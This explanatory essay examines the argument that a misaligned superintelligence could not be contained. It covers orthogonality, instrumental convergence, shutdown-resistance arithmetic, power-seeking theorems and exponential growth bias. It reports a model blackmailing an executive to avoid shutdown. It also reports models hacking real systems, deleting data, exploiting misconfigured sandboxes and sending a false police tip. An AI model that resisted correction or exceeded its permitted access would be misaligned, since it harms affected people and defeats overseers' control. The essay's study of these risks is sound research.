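# Why a misaligned superintelligence would be hard to contain, and why it could destroy what people value by using matter for its own ends

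## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people could not control an AI far more capable than they are if its goals took no account of them. They add that such a system would probably destroy people, and much of what people value, by using the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed this argument since the 1950s. It concerns what would happen if such a system existed, so someone can accept it and still doubt that anyone will build one.

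A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, and humanity's organised efforts, at nearly all planning, science and engineering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, because Deep Blue could only play chess. It also excludes the scientific community, which is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and cannot hold a conversation. *The Problem*, a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week, each scientist would do about two hundred years of thinking.

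A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from what its makers and other people want. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has the goal of winning in the sense that it finds moves that lead back towards a win whatever its opponent does. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having feelings.

### The five premises

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals leave people out. It gives human welfare no weight, for or against.
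3. Such goals give it reason to resist correction and to gather resources.
4. It outgrows human attempts to contain or stop it, because its abilities multiply instead of adding up.
5. Using the matter and energy people live on serves its goals.

If all five premises hold, people lose control of their future and probably their lives. An indifferent optimiser is a system that fits premise 2 and is good at finding ways to get what it aims for. Correction in premise 3 means changing a system's goals, retraining it or switching it off. "Multiply" in premise 4 refers to the idea that each gain in ability helps to produce the next, and that a finished AI, being software, takes almost no effort to copy.

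If premise 3 is false, a system with bad goals might still let its makers retrain it, and the bad goals would be a bug that is expensive to fix. If premise 4 is false, the system would resist its makers and lose. If premise 5 is false, people might survive under a system that ignored them but have no real say over their future, which is usually called disempowerment. Even without premise 5, though, losing control could lead to extinction. MIRI points out that people could build a second superintelligence with rival goals, which gives the first one a reason to remove them even if it has no use for their resources.

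Researchers dispute premise 2, which this discussion assumes without defending. MIRI argues for the premise on the grounds that developers grow modern AI systems through training, which selects for good behaviour without showing what goal lies behind it. Evolution similarly "trained" humans to leave descendants, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end only until they invented junk food. Others agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly but think developers have a decent chance of giving it acceptable ones. Bostrom himself saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity.

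### Why intelligence would not guarantee good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The thesis answers a common first reaction to premise 2, that anything so intelligent would know better. The name comes from geometry, since Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as axes at right angles, with possible agents at nearly every point on the graph. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system lacks the memory to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

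Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A philosopher who believes in objective moral facts may reply that a fully rational being would grasp those facts and be moved by them. Bostrom does not need to deny this, because a being could be intelligent in his sense without being fully rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit: a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

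A system that plans and invents better than humanity would be dangerous whether or not philosophers agreed to call it rational. Bostrom excludes moral insight from his definition of "intelligence", and the objection that this settles the exchange in his favor by definition seems fair, but only as a point about the word.

The thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis removes one reason for thinking that premise 2 must be false, but it cannot show that premise 2 is true, or even likely. Bostrom also thinks that a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

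### The paperclip maximiser, and indifference

The standard illustration comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it ends up with the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that aim, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The goal is arbitrary and has nothing to do with people, so the disaster does not come from hostility toward them.

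The example is outdated in one respect. In 2003, developers could imagine writing a goal into a machine and getting it slightly wrong, but MIRI thinks today's developers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into a trained system at all. It thinks they are more likely to aim for one goal and have training produce an unrelated one. This makes little difference to the later premises, because a goal that leaves people out has the same consequences however the system acquired it.

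In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) worried that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. They dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would develop "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status". MIRI compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders clear although they have nothing against it.

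An enemy that hated people would go out of its way to hurt them. An indifferent optimiser would have no reason to harm people if leaving them alone didn't hinder its goals, but it also wouldn't give up any energy to spare them. It would have no anger to calm and no pity to appeal to, so people's survival would depend on whether they were in its way or living on top of something it could use.

### How the argument developed

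The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and asked where that would leave them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing added that even if people could keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled.

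I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval ciphers during the war, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

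Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version of the idea that later writers quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, reprints the passage, including Good's conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

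Most of the later literature is about that proviso, but Good did not treat it as a reason for delay. His abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He seems to have changed his mind by 1998, when, according to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote that he suspected such a machine would lead to human extinction. Bostrom's 2003 paper is somewhat hopeful too. After describing the paperclip disaster, he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could then protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology used by armies or terrorists.

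The argument's best-known sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 chapter by MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It appears near the end of a deliberately speculative story in which an AI that thinks a million times faster than people works out how proteins fold, orders the molecules it needs from commercial laboratories by courier, and uses them to start building machines that assemble things atom by atom. This takes about a week, which for the AI is 19,500 years. Yudkowsky stressed that he had made the scenario up and that a smarter mind might find a better route. He added that an AI with such machines could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would be fatal unless it chose the arrangement with some regard for people and other living things.

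"The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He meant that an AI with that much power over matter would kill people by default, unless it had a motive to spare them. The atoms stand for everything physical that people depend on, including air, water and sunlight. The same chapter raised the possibility of a first-mover effect, in which the first mind past some threshold of ability determines the outcome for everyone.

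Bostrom (2014) made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence*. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People have the advantage of building the superintelligence, but they probably get only one chance. Once an unfriendly (an older term for misaligned) superintelligence existed, it would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

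Bostrom made that last claim without a "probably", although the same preface warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong. His first chapter describes how economic growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but says that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rely on extending such growth curves. Showing that the curves mislead would therefore not be enough to refute his case.

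The bluntest versions of the argument appeared in 2025. MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February and on the discussion forum LessWrong in August. It makes five main claims: AI ability will not stop at the human level; a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals; those goals will very likely be the wrong ones; building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal; and governments could still avert the catastrophe if they acted forcefully enough. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is almost word for word a sentence from *The Problem*. MIRI differs from Bostrom mainly in being more confident about premise 2. Bostrom thought the problem of control looked quite difficult, while MIRI thinks the expected outcome is human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything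 like current methods.

### AI and expert opinion in December 2026

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but AI systems now do a good deal of the work of making better AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to the crucial role in AI engineering of coding agents, which are programs that write and test software with little supervision, and suggests that this is arguably an early stage of the feedback Good described. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have moved earlier quickly since then. Many people now expect AI that matches competent humans at most mental work within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

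Estimates of the danger span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has called 10% over the next twenty years a reasonable figure, but in April 2024 he said he thought the risk was more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, said in 2023 that it was somewhere between 10% and 90%. MIRI gathered these figures to support its own case, so they lean towards higher estimates. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reports that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the more basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create even if the AI never escaped control. There are also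 doubts about how quickly the danger could develop. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion, and the point that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

These percentages are subjective estimates of different things. MIRI's is conditional on governments doing little, while Hinton's 10% covers only twenty years. Each also combines all five premises into one number, so two people who both say 10% may agree about very little. One may think superintelligence is far off, while the other expects it soon but trusts its makers to give it decent goals. Asking which premise someone rejects is usually more informative. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem*, for example, objected that its outlook depends on a very fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. The commenter thought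 that judging whether AI would take over would be far more complicated if researchers first had three years to work with near-human systems.

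## Why would an indifferent system resist correction and gather resources?

Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals, so it does not require anyone to build a wish for survival or power into the system. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea mainly to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who proposed it in 2008, and to Bostrom's 2012 paper on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that some things would improve a system's chances of reaching almost any goal in most situations, so many intelligent systems would probably pursue them.

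The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping the same goals, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Tarsney suggests that most of these candidates are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

### What an interruption costs

Imagine a system that runs a paperclip factory and has the number of paperclips as its only goal. The factory makes 10,000 clips a day and its machines will last 100 days, so the system can expect 1,000,000 clips if nobody interferes. But there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off after the first day, which would leave only 10,000. Its expected total is:

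0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 802,000

Ruling out the interruption would add 198,000 clips to that total. If doing so used up five days' production, the system would still end up with 950,000 clips, so a system that plans by this arithmetic would do it without any fear of death.

The figures stay the same if the operators want to retrain the system to make staples. It might make staples very well after retraining, but it has to choose beforehand, and its current goal gives staples no value. A parent would probably refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children for much the same reason, even if the pill also guaranteed happiness. The system's goal also gives it a reason to gather resources. If acquiring a second factory meant making 300,000 fewer clips now, but the factory would produce a million, the system would acquire it.

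This system values staying on only as a way to get more clips made. If the operators planned to replace it with a machine that made 20,000 clips a day, it would prefer to be replaced. It would also comply if resistance was unlikely enough to succeed. Suppose the operators will certainly switch it off after one day unless it resists, and will switch it off at once, before it has made anything, if it tries and fails. Complying yields 10,000 clips, and resisting yields an expected 1,000,000 times the chance of success, so the system should resist if that chance is above 1%. If the operators let it run for fifty days, the threshold would rise to 50%. A system too weak to win would therefore cooperate, and the operators could learn little from its cooperation about what it would do once it was stronger.

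### Counting goals

The factory example starts from a goal chosen to make the point, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about the whole range of possible goals. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which model a system that moves between states of the world by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a score and represents the system's goal. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible.

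In the simplest case, the system can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. If the rewards for these four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on kept *n* states open, the share favouring it would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 99.9% for a thousand states. Shutdown counts as a single state, whatever happens in the world afterwards, because the system can no longer choose between outcomes.

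The result holds even if the rewards aren't independent. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to the four states, and only six give shutdown the largest. The general proof swaps rewards between states in the same way. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

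"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concluded that agents that maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". It made a weaker claim about resources, conjecturing but not proving that optimal policies would tend to accumulate them at the expense of others. It also said that nobody yet formally understood when seeking power would mean disempowering someone else.

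The theorem also assumes that the system maximises its average reward over the long run. If only the next step mattered, the two actions in the simple case would be equally attractive, since each leads to one next state and neither state is more likely to give a high reward.

A larger limit is that the theorem describes optimal behaviour over a range of goals, whereas trained networks are rarely optimal and their developers don't choose reward functions at random. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good one. Training also may not turn the reward into the system's goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite later work by Turner for the view that reward adjusts a network's parameters without necessarily becoming what the network aims at. The three-quarters figure therefore means that someone who knew nothing about a capable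 and patient system's goal should expect it to favour staying on, not that a real system has a 75% chance of resisting shutdown.

### How much survives the objections?

Some philosophers think even this is too strong. David Thorstad (2024) argued that the theorems about power-seeking do not establish the claims made for them, or give much support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney accepts part of this. The theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a running total of rewards, and often a particular kind of environment. He therefore tried to do without both assumptions, and assumed only that a system ranks possible outcomes and maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by probability.

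Tarsney proved that a system with randomly chosen goals is more likely, though not certain, to choose an option that leaves open everything another does and more. If the option widens what the system can achieve in every direction, the system will almost certainly choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a system that keeps running can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been shut down. Free information fits too, since a system can always ignore it. I. J. Good had proved in the 1960s that free information never has negative expected value. Resources fit less neatly, because few help with every goal.

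These proofs apply to a limited set of real choices, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney also proved that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. Without knowing what a system wants, an observer often can't tell which option it would prefer. Tarsney thinks the prediction works better for systems with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, since total control would leave almost nothing closed off. A superintelligence might well be in that position, but only if premise 4 is true and people cannot stop it.

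J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) doubts that we can infer that a system will seek power just because it has some goal. He argues that randomly chosen desires make certain choices more likely without guaranteeing any, and he does not count power among the truly convergent goals. However, some of the tendencies he finds are close to what premise 3 needs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that they include biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options for later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set his paper aside because it mostly concerns single decisions, while dangerous cases would involve a sequence of them.

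Gallow seems to be right on the general point, since even in Turner's simple case a quarter of goals favour shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports his view and adds that the argument may also need technical assumptions about how an AI system is built. Premise 3 therefore has to assume that the system's goal extends some way into the future and that more resources keep serving it. This extra assumption is unproven but plausible, because developers have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue long projects.

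Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) argues that a means promotes a goal only if it does better than some alternative, and that extreme power-seeking often does no better than moderate power-seeking. Disempowering humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who summarise the objection, add in its support that specialised work may be more useful than general power-seeking. For example, a system that wants to prove a theorem might do best to work on the proof.

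They reply that a busy system could do both, much as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways. An open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, keeps benefiting from more resources. And if the system were far superior to humanity, taking control might require very little of it. That last reply answers Sharadin only if premise 4 holds. If humanity could fight back effectively, the drawbacks he describes would be real, and an indifferent system might well settle for less.

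Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider that an advanced AI might have no overall goal. It might instead have competing habits that training had rewarded, each active in its own context, as people often do when they act without much thought. They reply that such a system would still need to plan to do difficult work, and anything that plans can notice that resources are useful. Habits could also be dangerous, because training selects them for usefulness. This seems reasonable, though a system pulled in several directions would presumably be less relentless than the paperclip maximiser.

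### Could developers give it modest goals?

If the problem comes from open-ended goals, one remedy is to build systems with small goals that are soon finished. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of having fun tonight. In the factory, a system that cared only about making 10,000 clips today would lose nothing if the operators switched it off this evening. The role of patience in Turner's theorem also supports this remedy.

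A cap on quantity is not enough, though. Suppose the system has to maximise the probability that 10,000 sound clips exist at the end of the year. It will never be completely certain, so it can always count the clips again, guard the warehouse or make spares, all of which it can do better with more resources and with nobody able to interrupt it. A safe limit would have to cover effort as well, perhaps by letting the system stop when it was 99% sure.

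Yudkowsky doubts that limits on effort would last. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, he argues that effort is part of solving hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1, which took a hacking test where the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. It kept trying and got the answer another way. OpenAI had trained o1 on difficult questions by reinforcing the chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. This taught it to notice mistakes, go back and try something else, and a system with those habits will also keep trying when a task looks impossible. Similarly, Yudkowsky says, there is no equally simple version of the chess program Stockfish that wins just as reliably but lets its opponent have a pawn or two.

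He also argues that commercial pressure works against modest goals. If OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. This is probably the strongest part of his case, because modest goals protect people only if every developer sticks to building AIs that have them.

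Even a system that aims only for a "good enough" result might not stay harmless. It might find that the easiest way to get that result is to build a harder-working successor or rewrite itself as one, and the "good enough" standard doesn't rule this out. But Yudkowsky says only that this might happen. A successor with modest aims would also meet the standard, and he gives no reason to think it would be more difficult to build.

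His reply also does more to explain why a system would work hard than why its goals would extend beyond its task. Stockfish tries to win every pawn, but it doesn't try to arrange further games or stop anyone closing the program. In principle, a system could work just as hard on a cancer drug and then stop. Yudkowsky answers that goals covering the whole world are simpler than goals with added limits on space, time and effort. If training left a system with a hundred stray goals, he expects that at least one of them would always benefit from a little more energy. That is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it.

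### What have AI systems done so far?

Nobody can test premise 3 on a superintelligence, but weaker systems have shown some of the behaviour. The most direct evidence about shutdown comes from a 2025 test in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated business. In one run, the model worked out from emails that someone planned to shut it down and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios, and that other companies' models behaved in similar ways. The behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, so the figure doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

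It is less clear whether the model was reasoning about what it would lose if it were shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company also said that newer models no longer behave this way. If the model was imitating stories, better training examples might fix the behaviour. Instrumental reasoning would be harder to remove, since it could return with any long-term goal. Anthropic's later case studies still described models acting against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model.

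The most serious incidents outside simulations happened during hacking tests, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice target. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

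Mythos 5 also looked for money at one point, because its plan included something it had to pay for. This is the kind of resource-gathering Omohundro and Bostrom described, though on a very small scale and for an assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, tried to evade oversight or worked together. In some runs, they tried to stop. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation.

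A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so seven runs in 481 million would be a misleading rate. Such behaviour can be common when the opportunity is there. In a simulated copy of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own hacking tests with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 of those runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Both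 sets of tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less severe than the hacking incidents.

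At least one of these cases involved neither breaking a rule nor seeking power. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, used a police tip form to submit an invented sighting related to an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam. Sending it did not help the model survive or gain resources, and looks more like carelessness than what premise 3 describes.

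In broader monitoring, working around restrictions is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate at under 0.01% of responses, which would still allow up to a thousand cases in ten million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for escapes from sandboxes, the walled-off environments in which the company runs its tests. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through to outside resources. Models did exploit sandboxes that people had misconfigured, but they did not compromise any system outside them.

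## Why do linear intuitions mislead about growth?

Premise 4 is that an AI's abilities would multiply instead of adding up. People tend to misjudge quantities that multiply, even when they know the growth rate. So people who accepted premise 4 could still badly overestimate how long they had to act on it, though this tendency isn't evidence that the premise is true.

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it increases by the same proportion. An exponentially growing quantity therefore always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. Both quantities in this table start at 1. One gains 1 each period and the other doubles.

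| Periods | Linear | Exponential |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Suppose two quantities start at 1, and each period one grows by 1 while the other doubles. After one period, both equal 2. After twenty, the doubling quantity is about 50,000 times larger than the other, and half of its total was added in the last period.

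### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition (Stango and Zinman, 2009, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*). Research on it goes back to Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), who asked people to continue a growing series without calculating. An index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so at that rate it will reach about 22,000 in another five years.

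In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar describe the 1975 results with a simple model in which people apply a constant growth factor that is far too small. Most use about 20% of the true exponent when they see numbers, and about 4% when they see a graph. For this index, 20% of the exponent means multiplying by about 1.2 a year, which gives roughly 400 instead of 22,026.

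Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that a longer run of figures doesn't help people predict exponential growth. It does help to show the inverse of the series, such as the fall in land available per person as a population grows. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, the typical student's estimates reflected more than half of the true exponent, and the best quarter were about right. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias.

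The bias also shows up in household finances. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman report that consumers shown loan repayments implying a 50% annual interest rate typically underestimated the rate by about 30 percentage points. Their 2009 paper found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. Something else about those households might still explain part of this correlation, but a later finding described in Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2015) supports the link. Where regulators enforced laws requiring lenders to disclose the annual rate, the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar rates.

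*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) describes an experiment from March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of 459 students at Swiss universities answered one of four versions of a question about an outbreak with 974 cases. In one version, cases grew by 26% a day and the students had to say how many there would be after 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. That is much closer to 8,600, the total if cases rose every day by the same number as on the first day. Most of these students seemed to know about the bias, since 83% thought other people's guesses would be too low, but they guessed too low themselves.

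Students did better with other descriptions of the same outbreak. When they read that cases doubled every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000. When they were asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was exactly right. Graphs with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, can also help. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that predictions made on this scale came close to the true values.

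Schonger and Sele told students not to use calculators and paid them the same whatever they answered, so some may not have tried very hard. That is unlikely to explain the whole error, because earlier researchers had found the bias in people with mathematical training and in people who were paid for correct answers, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020).

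Lammers and colleagues ran three studies in the United States. In the first, people estimated the number of American coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, so difficulty with arithmetic was probably not the only cause.

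Another of the studies comes closer to isolating the effect of the arithmetic. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who had to work forward in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated the final number directly. They were also more willing to support social distancing, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the steps made no difference to support, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in forty.

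### Do people underestimate AI for the same reason?

In *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, Meikle studied this bias in people's predictions about AI. In September 2017 he asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks. Computers had already done four of them, including beating a professional at poker, but the median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. Between 5% and 15% of people, depending on the task, said computers would never be able to do it.

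Meikle attributes this to exponential growth bias, an error in extending a known trend. A simpler explanation is that many people hadn't heard about the poker victory, which had happened earlier that same year.

His evidence about the arithmetic is much clearer. He asked 455 people to guess how much a dollar would grow in a bank at annual interest rates between 10% and 500%. Over 20 years, 61% guessed too low at 10% interest, and nearly 98% did at 50%. At 50%, the dollar would have grown to $3,325, and the typical guess was off by $3,285.

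Another of Meikle's studies suggests that people can be very bad at compound interest without expecting AI to be slow. He expected ordinary people to predict a later date for human-level AI than experts had, but they predicted an earlier one, giving it an even chance by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered several years before. Presumably few ordinary people reach their views about AI by extending a curve.

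Meikle also found signs of wishful thinking. He gave 639 people forecasts about technology, some with a pleasant consequence and some with an unpleasant one. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.15 for the pleasant versions and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. But some of the unpleasant versions may have been less likely. One said that by 2040 all cars would drive themselves and people would no longer be allowed to drive. The pleasant version said only that passengers could sleep or watch films.

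### How much warning does a doubling quantity give?

Suppose a quantity such as infections, energy use or some measure of what AI systems can do is at 1% of the level at which it becomes dangerous, and doubles every four months. To reach that level, it has to grow a hundredfold, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. At four months each, that is about 27 months.

Now suppose someone extends the last four months in a straight line. In that time the quantity rose from 0.5% to 1% of the threshold, a gain of half a percentage point. At that pace, the remaining 99 points would take another 198 four-month periods, or 66 years.

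New measurements would correct this forecast, but slowly. A year later the quantity is at 8%, and a new straight-line forecast puts the remaining time at almost eight years, when it is actually about 15 months. After two years the quantity is at 64%, and the forecast is four and a half months instead of two and a half. That is fairly close, but it comes too late to be of much use to anyone who needs a year to respond.

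The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to start. Let *T* be the doubling time and *R* the time an institution needs to respond, including the time to notice the problem, agree on what to do and do it. Going back one doubling time from the threshold halves the quantity, and going back *R* halves it *R*/*T* times. To finish before the threshold, the institution must therefore start by the time the quantity reaches this fraction of it:

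2^(−*R*/*T*)

If the response time *R* is 24 months and the doubling time *T* is four months, the quantity doubles six times during the response. The institution therefore has to start by the time the quantity reaches 1/64 of the threshold, or about 1.6%. At that point, extending the last four months' growth in a straight line would put the threshold 42 years away. If the institution waits until the quantity is at 10% of the threshold, which may still look comfortable, the quantity will be 6.4 times the threshold when the response is finished.

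How early an institution has to act depends on how fast the quantity doubles. If an institution needs 24 months to respond and the quantity doubles every year, it can wait until the quantity reaches a quarter of the threshold. If the quantity doubles every two months, it has to start at 1/4,096 of the threshold. When growth is accelerating, doubling times get shorter, so the institution would have to start earlier than the current doubling time suggests.

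Misjudging the threshold does less harm than misjudging the doubling time. If the dangerous level is half what everyone thought, the institution loses one doubling time, or four months. But if it thinks the doubling time is six months when it is really four, it will start at 1/16 of the threshold, with only 16 of the 24 months it needs. The institution could also prepare in advance to shorten its response. Cutting *R* to 12 months would move the latest starting point from 1/64 of the threshold to 1/8.

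### What if the growth stops?

All of this assumes that the quantity keeps doubling until it reaches the threshold, and the psychology experiments don't support that assumption for AI. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a popular essay, compares people who doubt rapid AI progress with commentators who saw no cause for alarm when COVID-19 had infected only 300 people outside China. But it concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus. That seems right, because each infected person can infect several others, which was a reason to expect multiplication even before anyone plotted the cases. The corresponding reason for AI would be that AI helps to improve AI, which needs separate evidence.

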